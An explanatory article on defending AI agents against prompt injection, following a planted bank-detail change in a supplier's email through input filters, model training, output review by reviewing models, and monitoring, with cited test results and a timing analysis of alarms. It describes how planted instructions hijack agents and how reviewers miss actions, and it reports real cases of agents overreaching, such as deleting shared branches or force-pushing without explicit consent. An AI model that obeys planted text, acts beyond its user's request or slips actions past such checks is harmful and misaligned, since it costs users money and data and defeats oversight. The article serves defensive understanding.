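# Layered defences against prompt injection: output review, monitoring, and their limits when actions cannot be undone

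## What is prompt injection, and why is it met with several defences at once?

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model. The attacker places an instruction in text that the model should treat only as material to work on, such as a web page to summarise or an email to answer, and the model obeys it. If the model can only write, the damage is usually a wrong or embarrassing answer. But companies increasingly run models as agents, which carry out tasks over many steps using tools that can send mail, run commands or make payments. An agent that obeys a planted instruction can leak a file or pay a thief before anyone notices.

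No single defence reliably stops prompt injection, because of how a language model takes in text. Developers therefore layer several defences, so that an attack must get through each one.

### One sequence for everything

An agent runs in a loop, which *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) breaks into six steps. The agent receives a system prompt, which the developer wrote, and a request from the user. It may fetch documents from a database, and it may reason about what to do next. It then writes a tool call, which names a program to run and the values to pass to it. Ordinary software runs the call. The result goes back into the model's context, the running text from which the model produces its next step, and the loop starts again.

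A language model's context holds the developer's rules, the user's request and a stranger's email as one sequence of tokens (word fragments), with markers to show where each begins. A conventional program keeps such inputs apart and can give them different privileges, but in a language model the markers are just more text. Wang and colleagues trace the whole vulnerability to this missing separation of privileges, which lets untrusted text imitate trusted text.

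In a direct injection, the attacker types to the system themselves, typically to get round the developer's rules. In an indirect injection, the attacker writes something that the system will later read, and may have no access to the system itself. The victim is then the user, who has usually just made an ordinary request, such as asking for a summary of the morning's mail. Indirect injection is the main worry for agents that work through other people's documents.

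The weakness came to light in 2022. Preamble privately reported it to OpenAI, the developer of the language model GPT-3, on 3 May, according to the firm's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3*. The programmer Simon Willison proposed the name "prompt injection" that September in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) and often gets credit for it, but Willison (2025) points to a Twitter user, @himbodhisattva, who had coined it four months earlier. Willison's 2022 post responded to examples by Riley Goodside in which GPT-3, asked to translate a text into French, followed instructions in the text instead, even when the prompt warned it about such tricks. Four days later, Willison (2022) admitted in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* that he had no idea how to beat the attack reliably.

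Those early cases were mostly direct. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) first described the indirect kind and showed that it worked against Microsoft's Bing Chat and code-completion tools. Their list of likely targets included personal assistants that can read email, look up personal data and send email, though such assistants were barely on the market then.

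### Why there is no complete remedy

Willison had compared the problem with SQL injection, one of the oldest weaknesses of websites. Programs use the language SQL to send requests to a database. If a careless program inserts a visitor's text directly into a command, a visitor who types a fragment of SQL can make the database reveal or delete its contents. Parameterised queries fully prevent this. The program sends the command with a blank in it and sends the visitor's text separately to fill the blank, so the database engine never treats that text as a command.

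In 2022 Willison hoped for a language model with separate inputs for instructions and data. A reader replied that one of OpenAI's models already had them but still obeyed instructions in the data field. By April 2023 Willison thought the idea "extremely difficult, if not impossible" to implement on the models then available.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, argues that comparing the two attacks does harm because it leads experienced web developers to expect a similar fix. A database distinguishes the commands it carries out from the values it stores, and a parameterised query enforces that distinction. A language model only predicts the next token from all the text so far. David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs, where a candidate has hidden a line telling the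 model to approve the application. Nothing inside the model marks that line as part of a CV rather than an instruction to follow. Developers can label the data, train the model to rank instructions above it, or try to detect attacks, but each of these tries to impose a distinction that the underlying technology lacks.

David C suggests a different comparison, with the "confused deputy". The phrase comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, had permission to write in the directory where it kept usage statistics. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing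 information was lost.

Nobody had broken in, and every check had worked as designed. The compiler had authority from two sources, its own licence and the user's request, and no way to specify which one it was using. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries the right to write to it. Users can then pass on only the rights they hold, so the trick fails. Capabilities can therefore solve the classic confused deputy problem, but David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" because it has no equivalent way to separate its user's authority from the wishes of whoever wrote the email.

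Organisations should therefore reduce both the likelihood of a successful attack and the harm it can do. Where they cannot tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be unsuitable for the task. David C also recalls that SQL injection took about a decade of breaches to bring under control, although the remedy existed, and fears a similar wave of breaches as companies build language models into most of their software. Poireault (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, reported in June that Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software weaknesses, still called prompt injection an "unresolved problem".

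### A supplier's email

Suppose a company's office assistant is an AI agent that reads suppliers' emails and can draft replies, send mail and pay invoices. An email arrives in the name of the company's paper supplier. It contains an ordinary invoice and a planted instruction to replace the supplier's bank details on file with new ones. If the assistant obeys, the next payment goes to the attacker. Real suppliers also change banks and announce it by email, so the topic alone doesn't show that the email is an attack.

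The email first passes through an input filter, which should recognise the planted instruction and hold the message back before the assistant reads it. If the filter misses it, the model's training should lead the assistant to treat the instruction as part of the email's contents and not as an order. If the assistant tries to change the bank details anyway, output review, a check on what an agent writes or is about to do, should stop the change before it takes effect. An approval prompt requires an employee to allow or refuse the change. Ordinary program code enforces fixed limits whatever the model has written, and these can block any payment to an unconfirmed account. Monitoring records what the assistant does and should raise an alarm when a change of bank details and a large payment occur close together. Recovery means getting the money back, if that is still possible.

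The filter, the training, the review and the employee all make the payment less likely. A fixed limit can also make it less likely, or it can cap the loss from a successful attack. An alarm after the transfer helps only while the money can still be recovered.

### What filters and training achieve

Three rates describe how well such defences work. The miss rate is the share of dangerous actions that a check lets through. For an input filter, which judges text, it is the share of planted instructions let through. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions or texts that a check flags or blocks. The attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks that reach the attacker's goal, and it depends on everything that could stop an attack. If a filter misses the paper supplier's email, the theft may still fail because the assistant ignores the instruction or the employee refuses the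 change.

An input filter is usually a small classifier, a model that only sorts text into suspect and harmless. It gives each text a score, and whoever installs it sets the threshold above which it blocks text. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless text. Filters are the easiest layer to add because the agent itself doesn't change. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested fifteen filters on the tool outputs that an agent reads and found false-alarm rates from zero to over 90%. One filter, PIGuard, gave its highest possible suspicion score to a message confirming a password change. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and chat tasks, PIGuard flagged about 30% of harmless outputs. That would have stopped 60% of the tasks, because a task involves several outputs and one flag is enough to stop it.

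Liu then set each detector's threshold so that it flagged only 1% of harmless outputs. The best detector caught 82% of the planted instructions in AgentDojo and all of them in a second benchmark, which simulates customer service. PIGuard caught 95% on a third benchmark, made up of emails, tables and code, but only 2% on AgentDojo. Liu attributes this gap to PIGuard's training data, which included over a thousand complete inputs from the third benchmark. A buyer who relies on published scores could easily pick the wrong filter. Even the good scores are upper bounds, because the attacks were fixed in advance and an attacker who adapts to a particular filter would get more through.

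Even a 1% false-alarm rate matters when most emails are honest. Suppose the assistant reads 10,000 emails, one of which carries a planted instruction. A filter that catches 82% of attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate has an 18% chance of missing that email, and it holds back about a hundred honest ones. Business mail may well be harder to filter than average, since it is full of requests. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) found that a detector with an F1 score above 0.98 (a combined measure of how many attacks it catches and how many of its alarms are justified, with 1 as the maximum) still blocked about a third of a set of harmless texts on security-related subjects. Shire and Kim chose these texts to provoke false alarms, so the figure is not an estimate for ordinary mail. But none of the detectors they trained themselves reached an F1 of 0.95 with at most 10% false alarms on that set, at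 any threshold.

Training changes the model itself. Developers fine-tune it, adjusting its parameters on further examples that contain planted instructions, to favour answers that keep to the user's task. This defence has improved quickly. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports the AI developer Anthropic's published results for its model Claude Opus 5. Attacks on browser agents succeeded in none of 129 test scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, the attack success rate after fifteen attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for the previous model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) describes the later Claude Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model so far on an external benchmark of indirect injection.

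These results weaken the case for treating every agent as an easy victim, but they do not refute David C's argument, which concerns the lack of a guarantee and not the size of the success rate. Zero successes in 129 scenarios is statistically compatible with a true rate of a little over 2%, even if the scenarios were a fair sample of what attackers will try. A 2% success rate after fifteen tries is a strong result, but 2% on each try would add up to about 26% over fifteen independent tries, and an attacker can very easily send another email. More training does not always help either. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reported research in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warned that a large collection of attacks may be one attack repeated many times.

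So developers add further layers even to well-trained models. VentureBeat reported that in a coding environment, an automated attacker that adapts its attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8 on 7.03% of single tries, and on 2.09% once Anthropic had switched on additional safeguards, a reduction of about 70%. Other layers have drawbacks. Wang and colleagues tested eight defences and found none that was both trustworthy and fast while leaving the agent fully useful. Some of the stricter ones scored well largely by keeping the agent from acting on what it read, so they would be little use for an assistant that has to read invoices and pay them.

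An agent also needs defences at more points than a chatbot does. In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, Chu (2026) observes that a chatbot that takes one input and gives one output needs checks at only two points. An agent also keeps memories, makes plans and calls tools, and a defence at one component cannot detect an attack that travels through another. Chu describes a document that corrupts an agent's long-term memory during a routine web search and alters its behaviour in an unrelated session weeks later. If the office assistant had stored the false bank details in this way, a filter on incoming mail would not detect them on the day of the payment.

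## What can a check on the agent's output catch before an action is carried out?

Even if the office assistant stored the false bank details weeks ago, it still has to write a tool call before any money moves, and output review checks that call. Ordinary software holds the call while a program or a second model examines it, then either runs it or returns it to the agent with a refusal.

An attacker can phrase a planted instruction in many ways, but an instruction meant to steal money must eventually produce a payment. A check on actions therefore has fewer things to recognise than a filter on text. However, a payment looks the same whether the user or a stranger's email prompted it, so a good check needs some information about what the user wanted, which the simplest kinds of output review don't use.

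### Form and destination

A payment tool takes an account number, an amount and a currency. Ordinary code can reject a call if the amount is a sentence or the account number has too few digits. This check catches garbled calls and leaves less room for stray text in a field, but it can't catch a payment to a thief whose account number is in the correct format.

Rules about commands and destinations catch more. An allowlist limits the agent to named commands, sites or recipients, while a denylist blocks the named ones and permits the rest. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested both in *HarnessSecurity-Bench*, using coding agents, which write software and run commands on a developer's computer. They planted misleading instructions in documentation, tool descriptions and data that the agents would encounter during ordinary programming tasks, then switched each kind of rule on and off. All the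 agents ran on the same model, GLM-5.2. The attack success rate here is the share of the attacker's intended effects that occurred.

Command allowlists lowered that rate from 98.1% to 50.0% and reduced the legitimate work the agents completed by only 1.5 percentage points. Denylists lowered it from 41.7% to 1.3%, and the agents completed slightly more work than before, because some of the attacks had spoiled their reports. Zhu and colleagues tested each kind of list on only two tasks, with different attacks, and a denylist does well when its writer anticipated what the attacker wants, so these results don't show that denylists are better.

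The effect also varied widely between products, which the averages don't show. An allowlist cut the rate to 18.3% in the agent Qwen Code but only to 95.0% in another agent, gptme. Rules confining file changes to certain folders stopped every attack in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex CLI, but made no difference in Anthropic's Claude Code. Some attacks still achieved the forbidden result by using another tool or command that the rules permitted.

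Fixed rules of this sort can express only part of what people want to forbid. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) compared the security rules that developers write for Claude Code in plain language with the controls built into the product. An automatic classifier estimated that those controls could enforce 16.6% of the written rules, and the estimate from human labels was lower. A fixed rule cannot enforce "Never commit secrets", for example, because that instruction concerns a file's contents, not its location.

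### Links and images

An agent can leak data through its written answer, even if it has no tool for sending data. The answer can include a link whose address contains the data, and the server receives that data when someone opens the link. If the address is for an image, the program displaying the answer will usually fetch it without waiting for a click.

The usual defence is for the software that displays the answer to remove images and links that point outside a list of approved sites, or show them as plain text. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a variant for the agent built into Google's browser. When the model composes an address, a fixed check allows it only if it is known and public. This is much easier than working out whether the address contains anything secret, but it presumably also blocks some legitimate addresses, such as a private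 link to a delivery.

In Claude Code, a reviewing model checks for links that carry data in their addresses. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, it blocks by default the posting of a link to a public data-sharing service when the address itself contains the content, unless the user named that service. This rule allows exceptions that a fixed check can't, but it depends on the model recognising the case each time.

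### Comparison with a plan made beforehand

Allowlists are normally the same for every task. The office assistant needs permission to pay invoices, so its allowlist has to include the payment tool even when the user only wants a summary of the mail.

*PlanGuard* (Gong and Deng, 2026) instead draws up a list of the tool calls that each request should need. A separate model, the planner, writes this list using only the user's instruction and the descriptions of the available tools. Emails and web pages never reach the planner, so text planted in them can't alter the list.

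Software then compares each of the agent's calls with the plan:

- If the call is identical to a planned one, it runs.
- If the plan doesn't include that tool at all, the software blocks the call.
- If the tool is right but the values differ, another model decides whether the difference is harmless.

A model makes the comparison because two models rarely write everything the same way. The planner might write a date as "last_week" and the agent might write "lastweek", and an exact comparison would block the call unnecessarily.

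Gong and Deng tested this on InjecAgent, a benchmark of 1,054 indirect injections that try to cause direct harm, such as a money transfer, or to steal data. To keep the model's own training from masking the effect of the defence, they told the agent to obey any command it found in a tool's output. PlanGuard reduced the attack success rate from 72.8% to zero, with a false-alarm rate of 1.49%. The exact comparison alone also stopped every attack, but it blocked 27% of harmless cases in the direct-harm group and 38% in the data-theft group. In this test, the extra model made the system usable by reducing false alarms, but it stopped no additional attacks.

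The zero result is probably due in large part to the benchmark. It has 17 tools that users need and 62 that attackers want, so a typical attack calls for a tool that isn't in the plan, and comparing tool names is enough to catch it. An attack that uses the expected tool with a different value is harder to catch. A model must then judge the call, and in PlanGuard that model also reads the agent's stated reasoning, which the planted text may have influenced.

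Gong and Deng acknowledge a case almost identical to the paper supplier's invoice, in which the user says "Pay the bill in the email". The planner can foresee a payment, but the amount and account number are only in the email, which it must not read. PlanGuard can therefore confirm that a payment is expected, but not who should receive it. Gong and Deng suggest extracting such values with fixed rules, which they leave to future work. Open-ended requests, such as asking the assistant to deal with whatever came in overnight, are also difficult because they too give the planner little to plan from.

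### A model that judges authorisation

A reviewing model reads what the user has said and the action the agent proposes, then judges whether the user's words authorise the action. It doesn't need a complete plan to do this. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) describes a deployed system of this kind in unusual detail.

Claude Code originally required the user's approval before it ran a command or changed a file. Users who tired of approving actions could turn off all the prompts, but they then lost the protection. Auto mode is a compromise in which a reviewing model makes most of the approval decisions.

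The cases that prompted Anthropic's reviewing model mostly did not involve attackers. Anthropic keeps a log of incidents in which the agent went further than its user wanted. In one, the agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (parallel versions of a project) from a shared server. In another, it uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. Anthropic tuned the reviewing model mainly to catch such overreach and honest mistakes, because it thinks a dangerous action should be blocked whatever caused it. That is sensible, but it makes the published figures on overreach only indirect evidence about prompt injection.

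#### Which actions it reviews

Auto mode sorts actions into three tiers. The lowest tier contains tools that can't change anything, such as those for reading and searching files, and actions the user has approved in advance through a narrow rule. These run immediately. Broad rules, such as permission to run any Python program, don't apply while auto mode is on, because they would exempt the most powerful commands from review.

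Edits to files inside the project folder are the middle tier and also run without review. Developers normally keep projects under version control, which records changes, so they can inspect the edits later. The reviewing model checks everything else, including operating system commands, requests to websites, calls to outside services and changes to files outside the project folder. For the office assistant, reading mail would be in the lowest tier, saving a draft perhaps in the middle one, and sending mail or paying an invoice in the highest.

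The reviewing model works from a written policy. At its release, auto mode had more than twenty rules for blocking actions that destroy or leak data, weaken security, rely on untrusted sources, or skip a review that other people depend on. Under the policy, the model must judge an action by its real effect rather than its wording, so if the agent writes a script and runs it, the model has to assess what the script does. Anything the agent decided on its own counts as unauthorised until the user approves it.

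#### What it reads

The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Software removes the agent's explanations and the results of its tools.

Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from the reviewing model because they might persuade it, and it should judge the action itself. An agent trying to delete files may write that the user implicitly agreed to it earlier, or that the files are certainly its own. Anthropic also withholds tool results, because planted text enters through them. Suppose a file contains an instruction to send the project's passwords to an outside address, and the agent tries to follow it. The reviewing model never receives the file, but it can refuse the action simply because the user didn't ask for passwords to be sent anywhere.

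Anthropic also tried giving the reviewing model other combinations of inputs. Adding the agent's messages and the tool results made it worse at catching overreach. With the tool calls alone, it had the lowest miss rate but blocked actions that the user had plainly requested.

Because of this omission, if the agent cancels job "abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the reviewing model can't tell whether the agent found it in a list of the user's jobs or made it up. Anthropic accepts this limitation in return for protection against injection. According to *Choose a permission mode*, the current version also leaves out read-only calls and adds the project's standing instructions. It normally runs on Claude Sonnet 5, whereas the original used Sonnet 4.6.

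When one agent delegates work to another, the second agent receives its instructions where a user's message would normally appear, so everything it does looks authorised. Auto mode therefore reviews the assignment before the second agent starts. It also reviews all of the second agent's actions at the end, because planted text may have taken over the agent while it worked. If this final review finds a problem, auto mode only attaches a warning to the results.

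#### Two stages and their error rates

Reviewing every call carefully would be slow and expensive, so the reviewing model works in two stages. In the first, it answers with a single word, yes or no, and is instructed to block when in doubt. Most calls pass this stage and need no further review. If a call is flagged, the model examines the same material again and reasons through it before deciding.

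Anthropic tested the system on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, on 52 real cases of overreach, and on 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out.

| | False alarms, real calls | Misses, real overreach | Misses, synthetic data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage reviews only the calls that the fast stage flagged, and it can release them. Adding it can therefore only lower the false-alarm rate and raise the miss rate. The trade-off is still favourable in proportion, because the reasoning stage released about 95% of the false alarms but only about 4% of the data leaks and 11% of the overreaching actions that the fast stage had caught.

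Over a task with 200 reviewed calls, the fast stage alone would raise about 17 false alarms, and both stages together would raise fewer than one on average. Seventeen interruptions would lead many users to switch the checks off again. A false alarm in auto mode is also fairly minor, because the agent gets the refusal as a tool result and usually finds another way. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode prompts the user. A missed action may do much more harm than a retry, so the same balance wouldn't suit an assistant that pays invoices. A company could reasonably keep the stricter setting only for payments, where a few extra delays matter less.

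Anthropic calls the 17% figure "the honest number". It is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate for similar actions could be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%. The figure for data leaks is based on many more cases, but a program generated them. Those generated cases are closer to what an agent would do after a prompt injection, though real attackers may well be more inventive.

#### Misreading consent

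In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewing model identified that the command would delete files or overwrite a project's shared history, but treated something in the conversation as permission. In one case, a user had said "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, which is a set of proposed changes to a project), and the agent was about to force-push, which replaces the history on the server with the agent's version. Cleaning up might conceivably include that, but the user hadn't said so. In other cases, the user had approved one similar action earlier, and the reviewing model treated this as lasting consent.

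Anthropic has tried to correct the fault by rewording the instructions, but every version it tried did more harm than good. This isn't surprising, because people give agents short, vague orders to avoid spelling out every step, and a reviewing model that required explicit permission for each step would bring back constant approval prompts. The model has to infer some of what the user would accept. Anthropic advises against using auto mode as a substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

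#### The changes of August 2026

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on most individual and team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August, after auto mode did better than human approvers in a comparison. Anthropic has since extended the default to interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor generally.

The main change to the design was the addition of hard denies, rules covering actions that the reviewing model should never approve, even if the user asks. Sending code or secrets to an outside destination is now one of these actions. A user who wants to do it must leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Organisations can add their own categories.

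In Anthropic's rules, hard denies come first and have no exceptions. Softer rules cover destructive actions that may be legitimate. A listed exception or an explicit request for the exact action can override these softer rules. To authorise a force-push, for example, the request must say something like "force-push this branch" rather than "clean up the repo".

Hard denies address the consent problem by no longer leaving the reviewing model to decide whether the user consented when the possible harm is great enough. They don't prevent the other kind of miss, in which the model fails to recognise that an action belongs to the denied category, because a hard deny is a plain-language sentence that the model interprets, not a fixed rule. For actions that must never run, Anthropic recommends a separate list that ordinary code enforces before the reviewing model receives anything. The same applies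 to limits that a user states in conversation, because the reviewing model follows an instruction such as "don't push" but may lose it when the software condenses a long session to save space.

Other changes gave the reviewing model more facts. Before the agent uploads code, auto mode now checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted, because the same command can be routine for one destination and a leak for another. Before the agent runs a command that could discard unsaved work, ordinary software checks whether there is any unsaved work and passes the result to the reviewing model. These facts partly make up for the missing tool results, and they come from a source that an attacker can't alter by sending an email.

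### What OpenAI and Google chose differently

OpenAI released a similar feature for its coding agent Codex in April 2026. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) explains that Codex normally works in a sandbox, which limits the files it can change and whether it can reach the network. A reviewing model checks an action only when Codex asks to do something outside the sandbox. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions within OpenAI, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewing model approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

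OpenAI's manual page *Auto-review* describes a reviewing model that reads the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls with their results, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also look things up itself, as long as it changes nothing, so it could find out where job "abc123" came from. But text planted in a tool result can reach the reviewer as well as the agent, which Anthropic's design prevents.

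The published results don't settle which choice is better. Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review caught 90.3% of overreaching actions (a 9.7% miss rate) and 99.3% of actions caused by prompt injection (a 0.7% miss rate). The injection figure covers attacks that run an outsider's code, expose secrets or upload data. The catch rate falls to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering are included, although Trębacz and colleagues consider many of the additional misses too minor to block. These cases were all synthetic, while Anthropic's 17% comes from real incidents, so the figures can't be fairly compared. OpenAI's own testers found ways to mislead the reviewing model into approving commands, and Trębacz and colleagues don't expect this kind of system to offer firm guarantees.

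When a review in Codex refuses an action, the agent receives a reason and an instruction not to seek the same result another way. The user can overrule the refusal, but only for that exact action and a single retry. The retry is also reviewed, and some categories of action stay blocked even with the user's approval.

Google's User Alignment Critic reviews the actions proposed by the agent in Chrome, and it receives less information than either of the other reviewing models. Parker writes that it gets only metadata about the proposed action, with no unfiltered web content, and decides whether the action serves the user's stated goal. If it rejects the action, it sends the reason to the planning model, and after repeated failures control can return to the user. Parker argues that a web page can't influence the critic directly. The page could still influence it indirectly, because the model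 that proposes the action has read the page. The same is true of Anthropic's design. Parker gives no miss rate or false-alarm rate for the critic.

For payments, Chrome relies on the user as well as the critic. It asks the user to confirm before the agent visits any site on a fixed list of sensitive sites, such as banks. The agent should also pause before completing a purchase or sending a message, and either ask for permission or have the user take the last step.

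The effect of a reviewing model depends heavily on the product around it. Zhu and colleagues used the same reviewing model, Qwen3.8-27B, in all six of their coding agents, in place of each product's own approval arrangements. Overall, 29.2% of the attackers' intended effects occurred with the review, compared with 95.6% when the agents skipped approval. In Qwen Code, the review stopped every attack, but the agent passed only half of the checks on its legitimate work, compared with 94.6% without review. In Codex CLI, the review did little harm to legitimate work, but 81.7% of the attack effects still occurred. Part of this variation is probably due to how much each product allows without requiring approval, since a reviewing model can only refuse requests that reach it.

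### The supplier's email again

How much output review helps against the paper supplier's email depends on what the user asked for that morning.

If the user wanted only a summary of the mail, almost any of these checks would catch a payment or a change to the supplier's record. PlanGuard's plan would contain neither action, so a simple comparison of names would block both. A reviewing model would find nothing in the user's message that authorises them. Output review works well here even against a previously unseen injection, because it doesn't have to recognise the injection.

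Suppose instead that the user said, "Pay the invoices that came in this morning," and the assistant first tries to change the bank details. The user didn't mention that separate action, so a cautious reviewing model should refuse it. But the model might make the mistake that Anthropic found in its own system, and infer that someone who wants an invoice paid also wants the details updated. A hard deny on changes to bank details would rule out that inference, as long as the reviewing model correctly identified the action as such a change.

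The assistant might also leave the file alone and pay the account number given in the email. The user asked for a payment to the paper supplier, and the assistant proposes one with the supplier's name and the invoice amount. A reviewing model built like Anthropic's has the request and the call but not the email or the supplier's record, so it can't determine whose account it is. One built like OpenAI's could look up the record and detect that the number is new, but it would also read the email, which gives an ordinary explanation for the change. Chrome's agent is meant to pause and leave the decision to the user, who may have nothing to go on except the same email.

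Finally, the user may have read the email, believed it, and written, "The paper supplier has changed banks. Use the new details and pay." The request is now explicit and matches the action exactly. If the supplier really had changed banks, the user's message, the tool calls and the email could be the same word for word. A better reviewing model couldn't tell the two cases apart, because whether the supplier changed banks isn't recorded in anything it could read. Someone has to call the supplier on a phone number that was on file before the email came.

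## What does monitoring add, and when does an alarm come too late?

Suppose nobody calls the supplier and the assistant pays the invoice. The company now depends on monitoring, which means recording what the assistant does and examining the record, during the work or afterwards, to raise an alarm.

David C recommends logging enough to identify suspicious activity. This may include the model's full inputs and outputs, its use of tools and its calls to other programs, including failed calls. For the paper supplier's email, the log would contain the email as the assistant read it, the change to the bank details, the payment and the bank's reply. The company also needs to know what normal use looks like, including how often suppliers change banks, to judge whether a changed account number is suspicious.

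Output review holds an action until it has been checked, while an alarm lets the action proceed and notifies someone. The same detector can do either job. Anthropic's reviewing model works as a check, so a false alarm usually makes the agent retry once, and a correct refusal stops the payment. If a company used the same model only to examine a log, the agent would never have to wait, but an employee would have to spend time on each false alarm, and a correct alarm would come when the payment was already on its way.

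### Live monitoring, delayed review and sampling

Live monitoring checks each step as the agent takes it. How long this takes depends mostly on whether a language model does the checking. *CAITLYN* (2026) reports that simple pattern rules took under a millisecond per check but caught very little. The CAITLYN detector, which uses a language model, took 2.1 to 2.5 seconds per check and caught 64% and 76% of the attacks in two of the harder benchmarks. If an agent had to wait for each check, a task with 200 calls would take seven or eight minutes longer.

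*AgentWatcher* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate monitor. It first finds the passages that most influenced the agent's proposed action, and a second model then judges only those passages against written rules. On AgentDojo, this lowered the attack success rate from 22% to 1% or less, and the agent still completed 71% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 73% without the monitor. Selecting the passages first also means the second model needs less compute, because it has less to read.

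Delayed review examines finished runs, perhaps every night. It can use a slower model and consider a whole run at once, which helps when no single step looks wrong. However, if an injection triggers a payment, the alarm may come a day later.

Sampling takes even less work because it examines only a share of the calls. A random 1% sample has a 1% chance of including any particular call, so if ten calls in a million are malicious, it has only about a 10% chance of including any of them. Sampling is therefore reasonable for estimating how often an assistant exceeds its instructions but poor for finding a single theft. A company could monitor every payment live, review changes to supplier records overnight and sample the rest.

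### The timing condition

An alarm prevents a harm only if someone, or some program, can act on it in time:

*time to detect + time to respond < time to harm*

An alarm comes in time if *D* + *R* < *H*, where *D* is the time from the start of the harmful action to the alarm, *R* is the time from the alarm to an effective intervention, and *H* is the time from the start of the action until the harm can no longer be prevented.

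The condition comes from the security writer Winn Schwartau, who set out the approach for practitioners in *Time-based security explained* (Schwartau, 1998). Schwartau illustrates it with a jewellery shop whose window offers no protection. If the alarm sounds after a second and the police need two minutes to arrive, robbers have about two minutes to take what they want. A stronger window helps if it delays them for longer than that.

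Fast detection can't make up for a slow response. Slides from the security economics workshop WEIS (2017) describe flight ET-702, whose pilot hijacked it in February 2014. The pilot told ground control, so detecting the hijacking was easy. But the plane landed in Geneva at 6:02 a.m. without an escort from the Swiss Air Force, which did not operate before 8 a.m. on weekdays.

Suppose the assistant sends the supplier's money by instant payment, and the company has ten seconds to stop the payment. A live monitor raises an alarm after three seconds, but an employee needs twenty minutes to read it, check the account and contact the bank. The alarm comes too late, and even instant detection would not help, because the employee's response alone takes longer than ten seconds.

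If the bank instead holds the payment for a day, the same monitor and employee have more than 23 hours to spare. A nightly review might also be quick enough, although most of the day could pass before anyone responds. If the assistant pays on Friday evening and nobody reads alarms until Monday, even the one-day hold is too short.

Software can respond faster than a person by suspending the agent as soon as the alarm sounds. This won't reverse an instant payment, but it can prevent the next one. A check that must finish before the payment starts doesn't depend on a fast response.

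### How early a monitor can recognise the attack

Even a fast monitor can't raise an alarm until there is something to detect. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) examines this timing using about 6,200 synthetic records of agents at work. Each harmful run has a "harm window", which opens when the agent first commits to something harmful and closes with the tool call that carries out the attacker's goal. A monitor gets credit only if its first flag falls inside the window.

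For prompt injection, the median window was just two messages long. One monitor read the whole conversation but rated only the agent's current action, and its first flag fell inside the window in 94.9% of the attacks. Another read the same conversation but rated the messages' overall intent, and it separated attacks from harmless runs hardly better than chance. The harmless runs also contained planted instructions that the agent had ignored, so a monitor had to judge what the agent did, not just what the agent had read.

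Pramod and colleagues count a flag as timely even if it comes at the harmful tool call itself, which leaves no time for anyone to respond, so the 94.9% figure does not mean that a person could have stopped those attacks. For such a late flag to be useful, software must hold the call while the monitor assesses it, which makes the monitor a check.

The monitors had more time when a user split a harmful request into innocent-looking parts, with a median window of ten messages. Even so, monitors that judged the agent's actions placed their first flag inside that window in only 33–50% of cases. Most of the other flags came too early, often on preparatory steps that did no direct harm. An early flag may still prevent the harm, but a monitor set to react that early will probably also interrupt legitimate work.

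To gain time, a monitor could raise the alarm as soon as the agent reads a planted instruction. *The Window Is in the Reasoning* (2026) studied seven models and found that reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they act, partly decide whether to obey during those steps. The same agent can read the same text and obey it in one run but not in another, so no monitor can fully predict the outcome at the moment of reading. How much of the decision is already settled by then varies from model to model.

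### Why most alarms are false

Even a monitor with low error rates produces mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose a company's agents make one million tool calls, of which ten are malicious, and the monitor has a false-alarm rate of 0.4% and a miss rate of 5.7%. Anthropic measured these rates for its two-stage reviewing model on real calls and synthetic data leaks, respectively. On average, the monitor would raise about 4,000 false alarms and catch about nine of the ten malicious calls.

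- False alarms: 999,990 × 0.004 ≈ 4,000
- Real alarms: 10 × (1 − 0.057) ≈ 9.4

So about one alarm in 425 is real. In general, if *p* is the share of calls that are malicious, *m* the miss rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

*p*(1 − *m*) / [*p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*f*].

People who overlook *p* commit the base-rate fallacy. They assume that because a detector is right about 99.6% of harmless calls, its alarms are nearly always right too.

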